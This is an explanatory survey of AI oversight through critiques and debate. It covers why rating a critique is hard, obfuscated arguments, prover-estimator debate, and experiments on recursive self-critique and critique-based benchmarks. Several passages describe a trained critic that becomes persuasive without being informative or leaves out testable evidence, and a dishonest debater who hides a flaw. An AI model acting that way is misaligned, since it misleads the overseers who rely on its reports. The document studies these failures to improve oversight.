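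Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. Suppose two answers both mention the side effects of iron tablets, but one explains them better. Both would get the same true-or-false verdict, while ratings of 7 and 9 would train the model to prefer the better one. Accuracy doesn't measure how well a judge model separates such answers, so a somewhat less accurate judge can be more useful for training. However, the accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because only ratings get partial credit for being close to the label.

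Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with a 7-billion-parameter model. Verdict-first scored higher than critique-first on three of four tests, but its average was slightly lower (49.5 against 50.0) because of its lower score on the fourth. The evaluation relied entirely on language models. GPT-OSS-120B helped produce the accuracy labels, checked the critiques for consistency and graded the trained models, so its biases could have affected both the quality measures and the training results.

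## Why rating a critique is itself an oversight problem

Replacing language model raters with people would not be enough for very difficult work, because people can't reliably check the answers either. Human ratings help only if a critique is easier to judge than the answer it criticises.

### The assumption behind critique assistance

This assumption is older than today's critics. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, built it into recursive reward modelling, which trains a series of models:

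1. A person judges a first model's work on a task simple enough to judge unaided. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the first model trains against it.
2. The first model helps the person judge a second model's work on a harder task.
3. The second model helps the person judge a third, and so on.

In one published example, a model learns to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and a critic is another assistant of this kind.

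The scheme works only if, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions. An evaluator can check a bare "yes" only by answering the question again. They argue that the assumption holds again if the model must also explain its answer. The same applies to critiques. "This program is insecure" is about as hard to check as the program itself, but anyone can test the claim that the program lets "/safedir_private/keys.txt" through.

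Peer review has also been cited as evidence that assessing research is easier than doing it. Reviewing certainly takes less work, but that doesn't guarantee a reliable judgement. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they often disagreed.

### The analogy with short proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers a more precise version of the assumption. For example, finding a round trip through a network of towns that visits each town exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. NP is the class of problems like this, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption.

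Saunders and colleagues extend the analogy to critiques:

| What the person has to do | Problems that training could reach, by analogy |
|---|---|
| Demonstrate the answer | P (problems that a computer can solve quickly) |
| Check an answer | NP and its mirror image, co-NP, where a "no" has a short proof |
| Check a critique of an answer | The level above NP |
| Check a critique of a critique | The level above that |

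In the third row, the question is whether there is an answer x that survives every possible critique y:

∃x ∀y: critique y fails against answer x

The person only checks one critique against one answer, and the critic does the searching. If the critic would always find a valid critique where one exists, its failure to find one shows that the answer is good. The theory guarantees such a critic by assuming that the models have unlimited computing power.

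Real critics can miss flaws. Suppose an answer claims that no round trip exists. A critic can refute it by producing a trip. If the critic produces nothing, either the answer is right or the critic didn't search well enough, and no known method can always give a short proof that the answer is right. So the analogy supports the claim that people can check a flaw someone has found, but it gives them no way to confirm that a real critic found every flaw.

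### Validity and completeness

Rating a critique involves judging whether the flaws it describes are real (validity) and whether it omits any serious ones (completeness).

A rater can often check whether a critique is valid by looking at only part of the answer. In 3-SAT, one of Saunders and colleagues' artificial tasks, a model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. If a critique names a clause as failing, the rater only has to look up the variables in that clause. To confirm that the critique missed nothing, the rater would have to check every other clause too, which is the same as checking the whole answer.

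Local checks can even reveal problems nobody knew to look for. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that no human has discovered. Programmers who label code as safe or unsafe will all miss it, and so will a model that learns from their labels. But the programmers might recognise it at once if a critic pointed it out. This is the best argument for critiques, and it requires only that a critique's validity be easy to judge.

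Some flaws can't be checked by looking at only one part of an answer. McAleese and colleagues note that a complex bug can span many lines and be hard to locate or explain, a case they did not study. Saunders and colleagues give an example in which the checks are circular. Judging a plan to solve climate change may raise hard economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate.

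They also ran a small test of whether judging critiques can replace judging answers. Their model had to pick the honest summary from pairs in which the other was deliberately misleading. One method scored how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The other generated several critiques of each summary and scored how helpful the best one was. The second method improved with more critiques but never matched the first, and it seemed to be levelling off below it. The result counts against the assumption for these summaries, but it is weak evidence about harder tasks, because people could evaluate the summaries fairly well directly and the helpfulness scores may have favoured nitpicks. The artificial tasks can't answer the question either, since the researchers chose them partly because critiques were easier to evaluate than answers.

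Completeness is much harder to judge. Suppose a critique of the file-access function mentions only the problem with similarly named directories. A rater who doesn't know about symbolic links won't see that the critique is incomplete, and a rater who knew all the flaws could have written it themselves. When an answer is sound, the right critique is "I found no flaws", and the rater can judge it only by working out whether it missed any.

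Leike and colleagues face the same difficulty when they divide an evaluation among assistants. The division has to cover every aspect, because training may push any unassessed one in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one model propose the division and another point out what it omits. Somebody must then judge whether the second model's list of omissions is complete.

### What a completeness question measures

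On McAleese and colleagues' form, a 7 for completeness meant that the critique mentioned every clear and severe problem. But a rater can honestly give a 7 after looking for other problems and finding none, so the score shows only that the rater didn't find any the critique had missed.

The difference matters when the ratings train a critic. Suppose raters notice 80% of the time when a critique omits the similar-names flaw, but only 10% of the time when it omits the symbolic-links flaw. Omitting the first will lower the critic's ratings far more often, so training will teach it to report the flaw that raters already know about, although both flaws let an attacker read forbidden files.

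It helps to show raters several critiques side by side, and the contractors' form showed four. If one critique mentions symbolic links, the rater can check the claim and mark down the other three for missing it. Together, the four critiques give the rater a rough list of flaws. But a flaw that all four miss doesn't lower any of their ratings, and critics trained in the same way are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

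Researchers could avoid overstating what raters know by asking them, on the rating form, to name any problem the critique missed. A named problem is evidence that another person can check. If a rater names none, the researchers should record only that and how long the rater looked.

### When true and misleading critiques look alike

Validity also becomes hard to judge when raters lack the knowledge to check a claim. For example, one version of the file-access function might test the path exactly as the user typed it, while another applies `abspath` before testing it. A critic objects to both that a path containing ".." can get past the test. The objection is true only of the first version, but a rater who doesn't know what `abspath` does will find both critiques equally convincing.

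Saunders and colleagues call this a symmetry. They broke it by using the recorded flaws in their misleading summaries, but that is possible only when somebody already knows the truth.

Training a critic on ratings can make its complaints less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic writes convincing complaints about 18 of these and 24 of the 80 sound ones. An answer that gets a convincing complaint then has a 43% chance of being flawed (18 of 42). If training makes the critic more persuasive, so that it writes convincing complaints about 72 of the sound answers, the chance falls to 20% (18 of 90). This is the same as the share of flawed answers overall, so an evaluator would learn nothing from a convincing complaint, even though the critic's ratings would have gone up.

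The reward can also discourage evidence. Suppose a critic is 50% sure of a complaint. If it includes evidence that the rater can test, the rater accepts the complaint only when it is true, which is half the time. If raters accept 70% of expert-sounding claims without such evidence, the critic gets more reward by leaving it out. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces the wording that raters accept.

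It is unclear how strong this pressure is in practice. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate people, so they think it is unlikely to produce critiques that no person would have written. McAleese and colleagues did train CriticGPT on ratings, and they warn that the bugs it invents could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. But the planted bugs in its training data probably limited the pressure.

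### Obfuscated arguments

A critic may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to show where. Researchers encountered this problem in work on debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a person decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits Barnes (2020) with identifying the problem and reports that it arose naturally in her experiments.

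*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, but in which neither can find the flaw with a feasible amount of computation. A dishonest debater can produce one by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an opponent who has to say which subclaim is false can then only guess.

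Suppose a 100-step calculation of the load a bridge can bear contains one wrong step. An experienced engineer can tell that the result is too high, but each step looks plausible. If she picks a step at random as the wrong one, she has a 1% chance of being right. A rater who checks ten random steps will find no error 90% of the time, and would always find none if the calculation were correct.

The engineer's honest critique would be "At least one step is wrong, but I can't tell which." A misleading critic could write the same about a sound calculation, so a rater couldn't tell from the wording which critique is honest. The honest critique will also score low on a rating form that rewards specific, verifiable complaints. A critic trained on such a form might learn to leave out flaws of this kind, or to confidently blame a random step.

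### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Researchers would like to know how often a critic fails to report a flaw that the underlying model can detect. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing three abilities: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and bad ones (D) and critiquing them (C). They put all three on one scale by using each ability to choose between two answers to the same question:

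- **G** is the average quality of the model's answers, without any selection.
- **D** is the quality of the answers selected by the model's own score for how likely each is to contain a flaw.
- **C** is the quality of the answers selected through critiques. The model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less severe critique wins.

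One measure of quality is how often the selected answer beats an answer picked at random from the same two, counting a tie as half a win. Selecting at random scores 50%. A perfect selector scores 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same answer and the two tie (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75).

The most interesting difference is the CD gap, D − C, which is positive when the model can recognise poor answers better than a person can with the help of its critiques. For summaries, the gap was positive and roughly constant across model sizes, so larger models came no closer to explaining everything they could detect. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer instead of one narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

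The gap was also positive for 3-SAT, but it was negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. An appendix reports a third negative gap, for alphabetizing words. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps, which seem to imply that the model can explain more than it knows, come from the way they measured C. A critic of an addition can name a digit it is unsure about, and a program that checks the complaint against the correct sum rejects it if it is false. The critic can therefore guess without penalty, while the discriminator's wrong guesses aren't filtered out. They proposed replacing the outside check with the model's own helpfulness score, but didn't test whether this would reverse the negative gaps.

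A positive gap is also ambiguous. The discriminator might recognise a particular person's writing style and have learned that their summaries tend to be flawed, without detecting any flaw in the summary at hand, so the critic would have nothing to explain. The measurement for summaries also relied on people to say which answers were better, and those people missed flaws. Researchers couldn't measure the gap this way on tasks that nobody can judge.

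McAleese and colleagues also looked at the 10% of cases in which their largest discriminator, a classifier trained to spot tampered programs, was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught about 54% of the planted bugs in these cases, which suggests that discriminators miss bugs that models can detect.

This finding undermines the CD gap as a measure of withheld knowledge. If a model's critiques can reveal bugs that a discriminator confidently misses, D underestimates what the model knows, and a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that the critic reports everything. The 54% doesn't show that critics are better overall, because the researchers selected the discriminator's worst cases and did not report how the discriminator did on the critics' worst cases. The discriminators and critics were also trained separately, whereas Saunders and colleagues trained one model on every task to avoid differences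 in ability. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract a model's knowledge, and left the gap to future work.

### Ways to end the regress

If a rater can't judge a critique, another model can critique it, but someone must then judge the second critique. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes grow from one round of assistance to the next or whether good training can dampen them. The chain ends only when it reaches a claim that a person can check without more help.

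One way to make critiques easier to rate is to require checkable evidence, such as an input that makes a program fail or a passage that contradicts a summary. This removes the reward for vague, expert-sounding claims, and researchers have tried it in experiments without an answer key. It works only for flaws that can be demonstrated concisely. A critic that must always supply such evidence may stop reporting poor design or missing safeguards, and evidence of one flaw doesn't show that there are no others.

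Adversarial critics can help narrow a dispute until evidence settles it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a reviewer who claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The program's author traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes one library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

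Debate relies on a skilled honest debater and an attentive judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) studied debates between people about stories the judges had not read. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater could have used the evidence better, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. Having an opponent still helps. When judges had only one adviser, 52% of their mistakes involved failing to get key evidence from a dishonest adviser.

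Obfuscated arguments would defeat even skilled debaters, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules of debate. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities and the prover can't show which are unreasonable, so the argument loses. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computation comparable to the prover's.

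The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. A chain of 100 independent steps, all of which must hold, is 90% likely to be right if each step is 99.9% certain, but only 37% likely if each is 99% certain. Such a chain would probably be unstable even if every step were true. The proof also depends on exactly how stability is defined. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly. These are mathematical results, so they don't show that trained models would behave like the ideal players.

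A simpler method is to have an expert examine a random sample of critiques in full and compare the results with the ordinary ratings. If 200 checks turn up no serious omission, the true rate of serious omissions is probably below 1.5%. Those checks would take about 167 hours at the 50 minutes per program that McAleese and colleagues' contractors needed, and even a 1% rate could be far too high if the omitted flaws are dangerous. Experts may also share the raters' blind spots, and nobody can do the checking on tasks that are beyond every expert.

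Planted flaws offer a way to calibrate the raters. Let d be the share of critiques that raters mark as incomplete when the critique missed a planted flaw, and e the share they mark as incomplete when it missed nothing. If they mark a share o of critiques of ordinary answers as incomplete, the share that really are incomplete is:

m = (o − e) / (d − e)

With d = 0.4, e = 0.1 and o = 0.19, the estimate is 30%, well above the 19% that raters reported. But this assumes that natural omissions are as noticeable as planted ones. If raters notice natural omissions only half as often, so that d is 0.2 for them, the same ratings imply that 90% of critiques are incomplete. As d approaches e, the ratings stop carrying information about omissions and can't be corrected. Calibration is least reliable for the flaws that raters most need help to see, because nobody can plant a flaw that nobody understands.

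## Experiments where no answer key exists

Three recent studies look for a standard that needs neither planted flaws nor an answer key. One has people judge critiques of critiques, one accepts any answer that critics fail to refute, and one has experts rate critiques of arguments whose conclusions may never be settled.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the original answer, and that each further level of critique is easier still. They compare this to a manager who evaluates a subordinate's assessment without going through all the details. If they are right, people who can't judge an answer directly could still supervise it by judging critiques a few levels up.

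Their procedure uses multiple-choice questions:

1. Two people each answer the question and explain their reasoning.
2. Two people each read both answers, write a critique comparing them, and choose an answer of their own.
3. One person reads the answers and both critiques, critiques the critiques, and again chooses an answer. With two such people, the process can continue to another level.

Nobody rates the critiques themselves. The score at each level is the share of chosen answers that match the exam's answer key.

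In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked through five sets of 64 exam questions, covering English reading, Chinese reading, school mathematics, visual puzzles and the Chinese civil service exam. These are the averages over the five sets, calculated from the published results:

| Level | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 64.3% | 3.6 | 16.8 |
| Critique | 75.7% | 3.9 | 15.4 |
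| Critique of critiques | 80.3% | 4.0 | 13.8 |

People became more accurate, more confident and slightly faster, but they also had more of other people's work to draw on. A critique of critiques rests on five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote that takes about the same effort, either among five separate answers or among three critiques of the same two answers:

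| Questions | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

The critique of critiques beat the vote among answers by 4.5 percentage points on average, but it beat the vote among critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question in 64. This is some evidence that critiques are a better use of effort than extra answers, but very little evidence that the second level adds anything. A third level, which the researchers tried on two sets, beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, a difference of two or three questions.

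People did more than count the opinions in front of them. A simple vote among the earlier answers and critiques each person had read would have been 3 to 9 points less accurate than the critique of critiques.

The second experiment is closer to the intended use, because models wrote everything except the final judgement and the questions were harder for the people than for the models. The table shows how often people were right at each level:

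| Questions and model | Model's first answers | People alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

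In mathematics, average confidence rose from 2.2 without help to 3.1 or 3.5 at the last level, and in English it rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The average time fell from about 23 minutes to 17, except in mathematics with the larger model, where it hardly changed.

In 10 of the 12 comparisons, people were more accurate than the model output they were judging. This is encouraging, because people working alone did worse than the models. But most of the improvement came from just seeing the model's answers. Accuracy didn't rise steadily through the levels in any of the four rows, and at the last level it averaged only 2 points higher than when people judged the answers directly. Wen and colleagues report no voting baseline for this experiment, so a vote among several of the model's answers might have been as accurate as the people.

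When models did every step themselves, critiques at any level mostly struggled to beat the first answers. Wen and colleagues looked more closely at two small models, using only questions that each model answered correctly less than 70% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, the third level was less accurate than a single critique on four of five datasets. For Qwen2.5 14B, it was more accurate on four of five, but by 1.3 points at most. Even these results may overstate the benefit of critiques, because choosing questions with low-scoring answers also selects questions on which the model scored low by chance. Voting is also a weak baseline on such questions, because it makes a model that is usually wrong even more likely to be wrong.

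The most worrying result is what happened when both of the original answers were wrong:

| Original answers | Gemma's critique was right | Qwen's critique was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Qwen almost always accepted two answers that were both right or both wrong. Further levels didn't help, and by the third level, both models recovered from two wrong answers less than 3% of the time. Stronger models may do better, and Wen and colleagues don't report this breakdown for people. But a procedure that mostly chooses between existing answers is unlikely to produce the right one if nobody at the bottom of the chain has found it.

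The experiments used answer keys only for scoring, so the procedure could run without one. But then nobody could tell whether the final judgement was right, and the evidence that it usually is comes from multiple-choice exam questions.

### Answers that nobody has refuted

An alleged error in a proof is often easier to check than the whole proof. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build a benchmark on this difference, using four definitions:

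- **Witness:** evidence of an error that somebody can check by looking at only a small part of the answer, such as a counterexample, a failing test or two lines that contradict each other.
- **Verifier:** a person or model with a limited budget of effort, who upholds a witness, rejects it or leaves the matter unresolved. A verifier must never uphold an invalid witness.
- **Valid critique:** a claim accompanied by a witness that the verifier upholds.
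- **Critique-resilient answer:** an answer against which a particular set of critics has produced no valid critique.

For the file-access function, the path "/safedir_private/keys.txt" is a witness. The statement "This path check is unsafe" is true, but it isn't a valid critique because it doesn't include a witness.

Critics can make three types of claim. They can claim that the answer is incorrect, in which case they must identify a specific error. They can claim that the answer is obscure, meaning that nobody can check it with reasonable effort, for example because a crucial step has no justification. They can also claim that the question is ill-posed, meaning ambiguous or contradictory, and if the verifier upholds this, the question is thrown out. Obscurity claims let critics counter obfuscated arguments by showing that a step is unsupported, without proving it false. But they also mean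 that a correct answer can lose if it is badly explained.

The detailed rules treat critiques more sensibly than verdict matching does. A critique fails if it rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason, such as calling the file-access function insecure solely because of "..". Nitpicks also fail. But a critique that reports one real error and one invented error succeeds, so the mixed critique would score as well as one with no false claims.

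Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, in five steps:

1. A model writes a question in one of 44 areas of mathematics, along with its own answer.
2. The other seven models look for flaws in both. A single upheld critique removes the question, but the model gets up to five attempts in total to write a valid one.
3. The other seven models answer the question. Its author either accepts each answer or critiques it.
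4. If there is a critique, the two models can debate it for up to five turns each.
5. The remaining six models vote on the critique. Unless they agree unanimously, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

In one dispute, an answer about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, a measure of an operator's size, but called it the trace norm. A judge can check the name against a textbook definition without following the rest of the answer. The model that wrote the answer conceded the mistake. All the judges upheld the critique except GPT-3.5, which explained that the critique was valid and then voted against it.

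Of 2,464 possible pairings of a question with an answering model, 1,897 remained after the second step. The models failed to answer in 78 of these. The questions' authors accepted 1,201 answers and critiqued 618, and judging by the published totals, 593 of those critiques succeeded. Only 44 of the disputes over answers went to people. Including trial runs and disputes about questions, people decided 186 claims in about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim. That is much less work than checking every answer in full, though even a narrow claim can take a while to check.

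To rank the models, Marro and colleagues fit a formula similar to the one behind Elo scores:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answering model, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder that question is than its author's average. The fitted scores predicted the results on unseen questions with 92% accuracy, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result. The β scores also correlated with results on three mathematics competitions, at 0.82 to 0.85. The competitions are a fairly easy test, because four of the models are very good at them and the other four are poor, so any reasonable method should separate the two groups. This comparison also relies on the competitions' answer keys.

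The formula can't show how good a model is as a critic. An answer might survive critique because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error, and the data look the same in both cases. Marro and colleagues therefore combine a model's ability to write hard questions and its ability to find errors into a single score, α.

The result also depends heavily on which critics took part. The definition allows for a set of critics, but only the question author's own answer faced all the other models. Every other answer faced only the question's author, and 1,201 of the 1,226 surviving answers survived because that author accepted them. An answer that GPT-3.5 accepted therefore counts as correct in the same way as one that GPT-5.2 accepted.

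Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by having GPT-5.4 compare surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as critics improve. But the comparisons group answers by the models that wrote them rather than by critic, so they mainly show that strong models contradict each other less. The method also can't detect a mistake that both answers share.

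In a further test, GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's critiques, even though the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 to 99% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. However, the published F1 scores are within 0.001 of the values expected if the test had covered only critiques that alleged an error. In that case, the 88% to 96% is precision, and the test does not measure how many errors each critic missed, so GPT-3.5 could be right about nearly every error it reports and still miss most errors.

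There is better evidence that weak models can settle disputes. When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with any one of the eight models, the ranking of the answering models barely changed (rank correlation of at least 0.976). The debates may partly explain this. The judges' instructions say that a concession confirms the critique, so a judge that can't follow the mathematics can still settle a dispute by noticing that one side has conceded.

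### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Many philosophical questions have no such witnesses. No counterexample will settle whether utilitarianism is true, but people who disagree about it can often agree that a particular objection is serious. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* relies on this kind of agreement. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts, mostly about philosophy, AI safety and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper, one of the researchers, rated nearly all of the critiques, and five other people rated some.

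Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | Question |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's own statements is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what it is arguing? |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument? |
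| Single issue | Does it stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

One of the texts is a purported derivation of an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

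One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. All three raters gave the critique 1.00 for centrality, since the argument would fail if the objection held, but they gave it 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10 for strength. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave this critique 1.00 for both centrality and strength.

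The product of the two scores measures how far a critique refutes the whole position. It is close to 0 for the first critique and exactly 1 for the second, although their centrality is the same. A strong critique can also have a product near 0. For example, a convincing objection that Aunt Dahlia must have some false beliefs would have low centrality, because the text only has to show that a moral conclusion can follow from descriptive premises.

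Multiplying centrality by strength also removes a common source of disagreement between raters. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails a supposedly essential criterion that is really unimportant. One rater may call this a weak attack on a central claim, and another a strong attack on a minor one. Similarly, in the published ratings of a real critique of approval voting, one rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94, but the products are 0.34 and 0.32.

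### How far the experts agreed

To compare raters, the researchers average the differences between their scores, giving half the weight to the overall score. On this measure, 0 means identical ratings. Three other raters' scores differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.14 to 0.16 on the critiques they shared with her, and GPT-5's scores differed from hers by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same critiques.

The researchers also had four people separately rate 52 critiques and two more rate some of them. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. They differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5, which took no part in the discussion, differed from that average by 0.169.

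The final average is computed from the raters' own scores, so these figures make them look somewhat closer to it than an equally good outsider would. Raters can also converge because a colleague argues well or won't give way. Still, most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and a conversation can genuinely resolve those. One case supports the idea behind the dataset, because raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

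Three large disagreements remained. One concerned a text arguing that only interference by other people can make a person unfree. The critique compares somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. Cooper rated it 0.35 overall, and three others rated it between 0.70 and 0.78. The critique works only if the reader shares this intuition, and readers who do are more likely to reject the original position anyway. For arguments like this one, it is hard to rate the critique without also judging the conclusion.

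The raters were also a small group of colleagues with similar interests. The researchers acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions.

### Judge models on philosophical critiques

The researchers then tested whether judge models rank critiques of the same text in the same order as Cooper. If a model prefers the worse of two critiques, its error is the difference between Cooper's overall ratings, so confusing a 0.9 with a 0.1 costs much more than confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43. These are some of the averages over 856 pairs:

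| Judge model | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Random ratings put about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so getting every pair wrong would give an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is roughly 23% of that, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 misjudged only 8% of the pairs. The manuscript dates from September 2025 and GPT-5 is the newest judge model in it, so current models may well do better.

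Extended reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and most of the changes were small compared with the margin of error. The researchers suspect that models learn extended reasoning mainly from mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. But every model was instructed to think step by step, so even the versions without extended reasoning did some, and the experiment tested only the effect of adding more.

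Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument an overall rating of 0.9. The critique fails because the argument's first premise only describes a belief. The model noted this but then decided that the premise "smuggles in" moral content anyway. The researchers call this a typical failure and report that adding worked examples to the instructions made models reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these mistakes.

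Good scores on this dataset don't necessarily show good philosophical judgement. The researchers warn that the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a critique, without following its argument. Reporting the ranking error separately for pairs in which models wrote both critiques would show how much this affects the scores.

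Other features of the dataset could raise or lower the scores. The researchers deliberately added critiques on which their best judge models disagreed, which makes the test harder for similar models. But Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest judge models. If she changed some of them after seeing a model's reasons, her ratings moved closer to the models' ratings.

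### What takes the place of the truth

Each study replaces an answer key with something people can observe, and each needs some other evidence that the replacement is any good:

| Study | What replaces the answer key | Evidence for the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The answer chosen at the top level | Exams with answer keys |
| Marro and colleagues | The absence of an upheld critique | Competitions with answer keys, and GPT-5.4's judgement |
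| *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* | Ratings by a few experts | The experts' agreement with each other |

None of the replacements can reveal a flaw that everyone involved has missed. Suppose a programmer has fixed the file-access function's problem with similar directory names, but nobody has noticed its problem with symbolic links. People at every level of critique would approve the function, and it would also be critique-resilient. The rubric for arguments wouldn't help, because it measures how much damage a critique does, not whether the critique missed a better objection.

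The three approaches differ more in what happens once somebody discovers the problem with symbolic links. Under Marro and colleagues' definition, a single working example overturns the earlier result, and researchers can run stronger critics on the old answers to look for more such cases. Acceptance of an answer is therefore always provisional, although an upheld critique is meant to be final. Majority votes and average ratings don't make this distinction, so a new discovery would be one more opinion among many unless people went back and judged the answer again.
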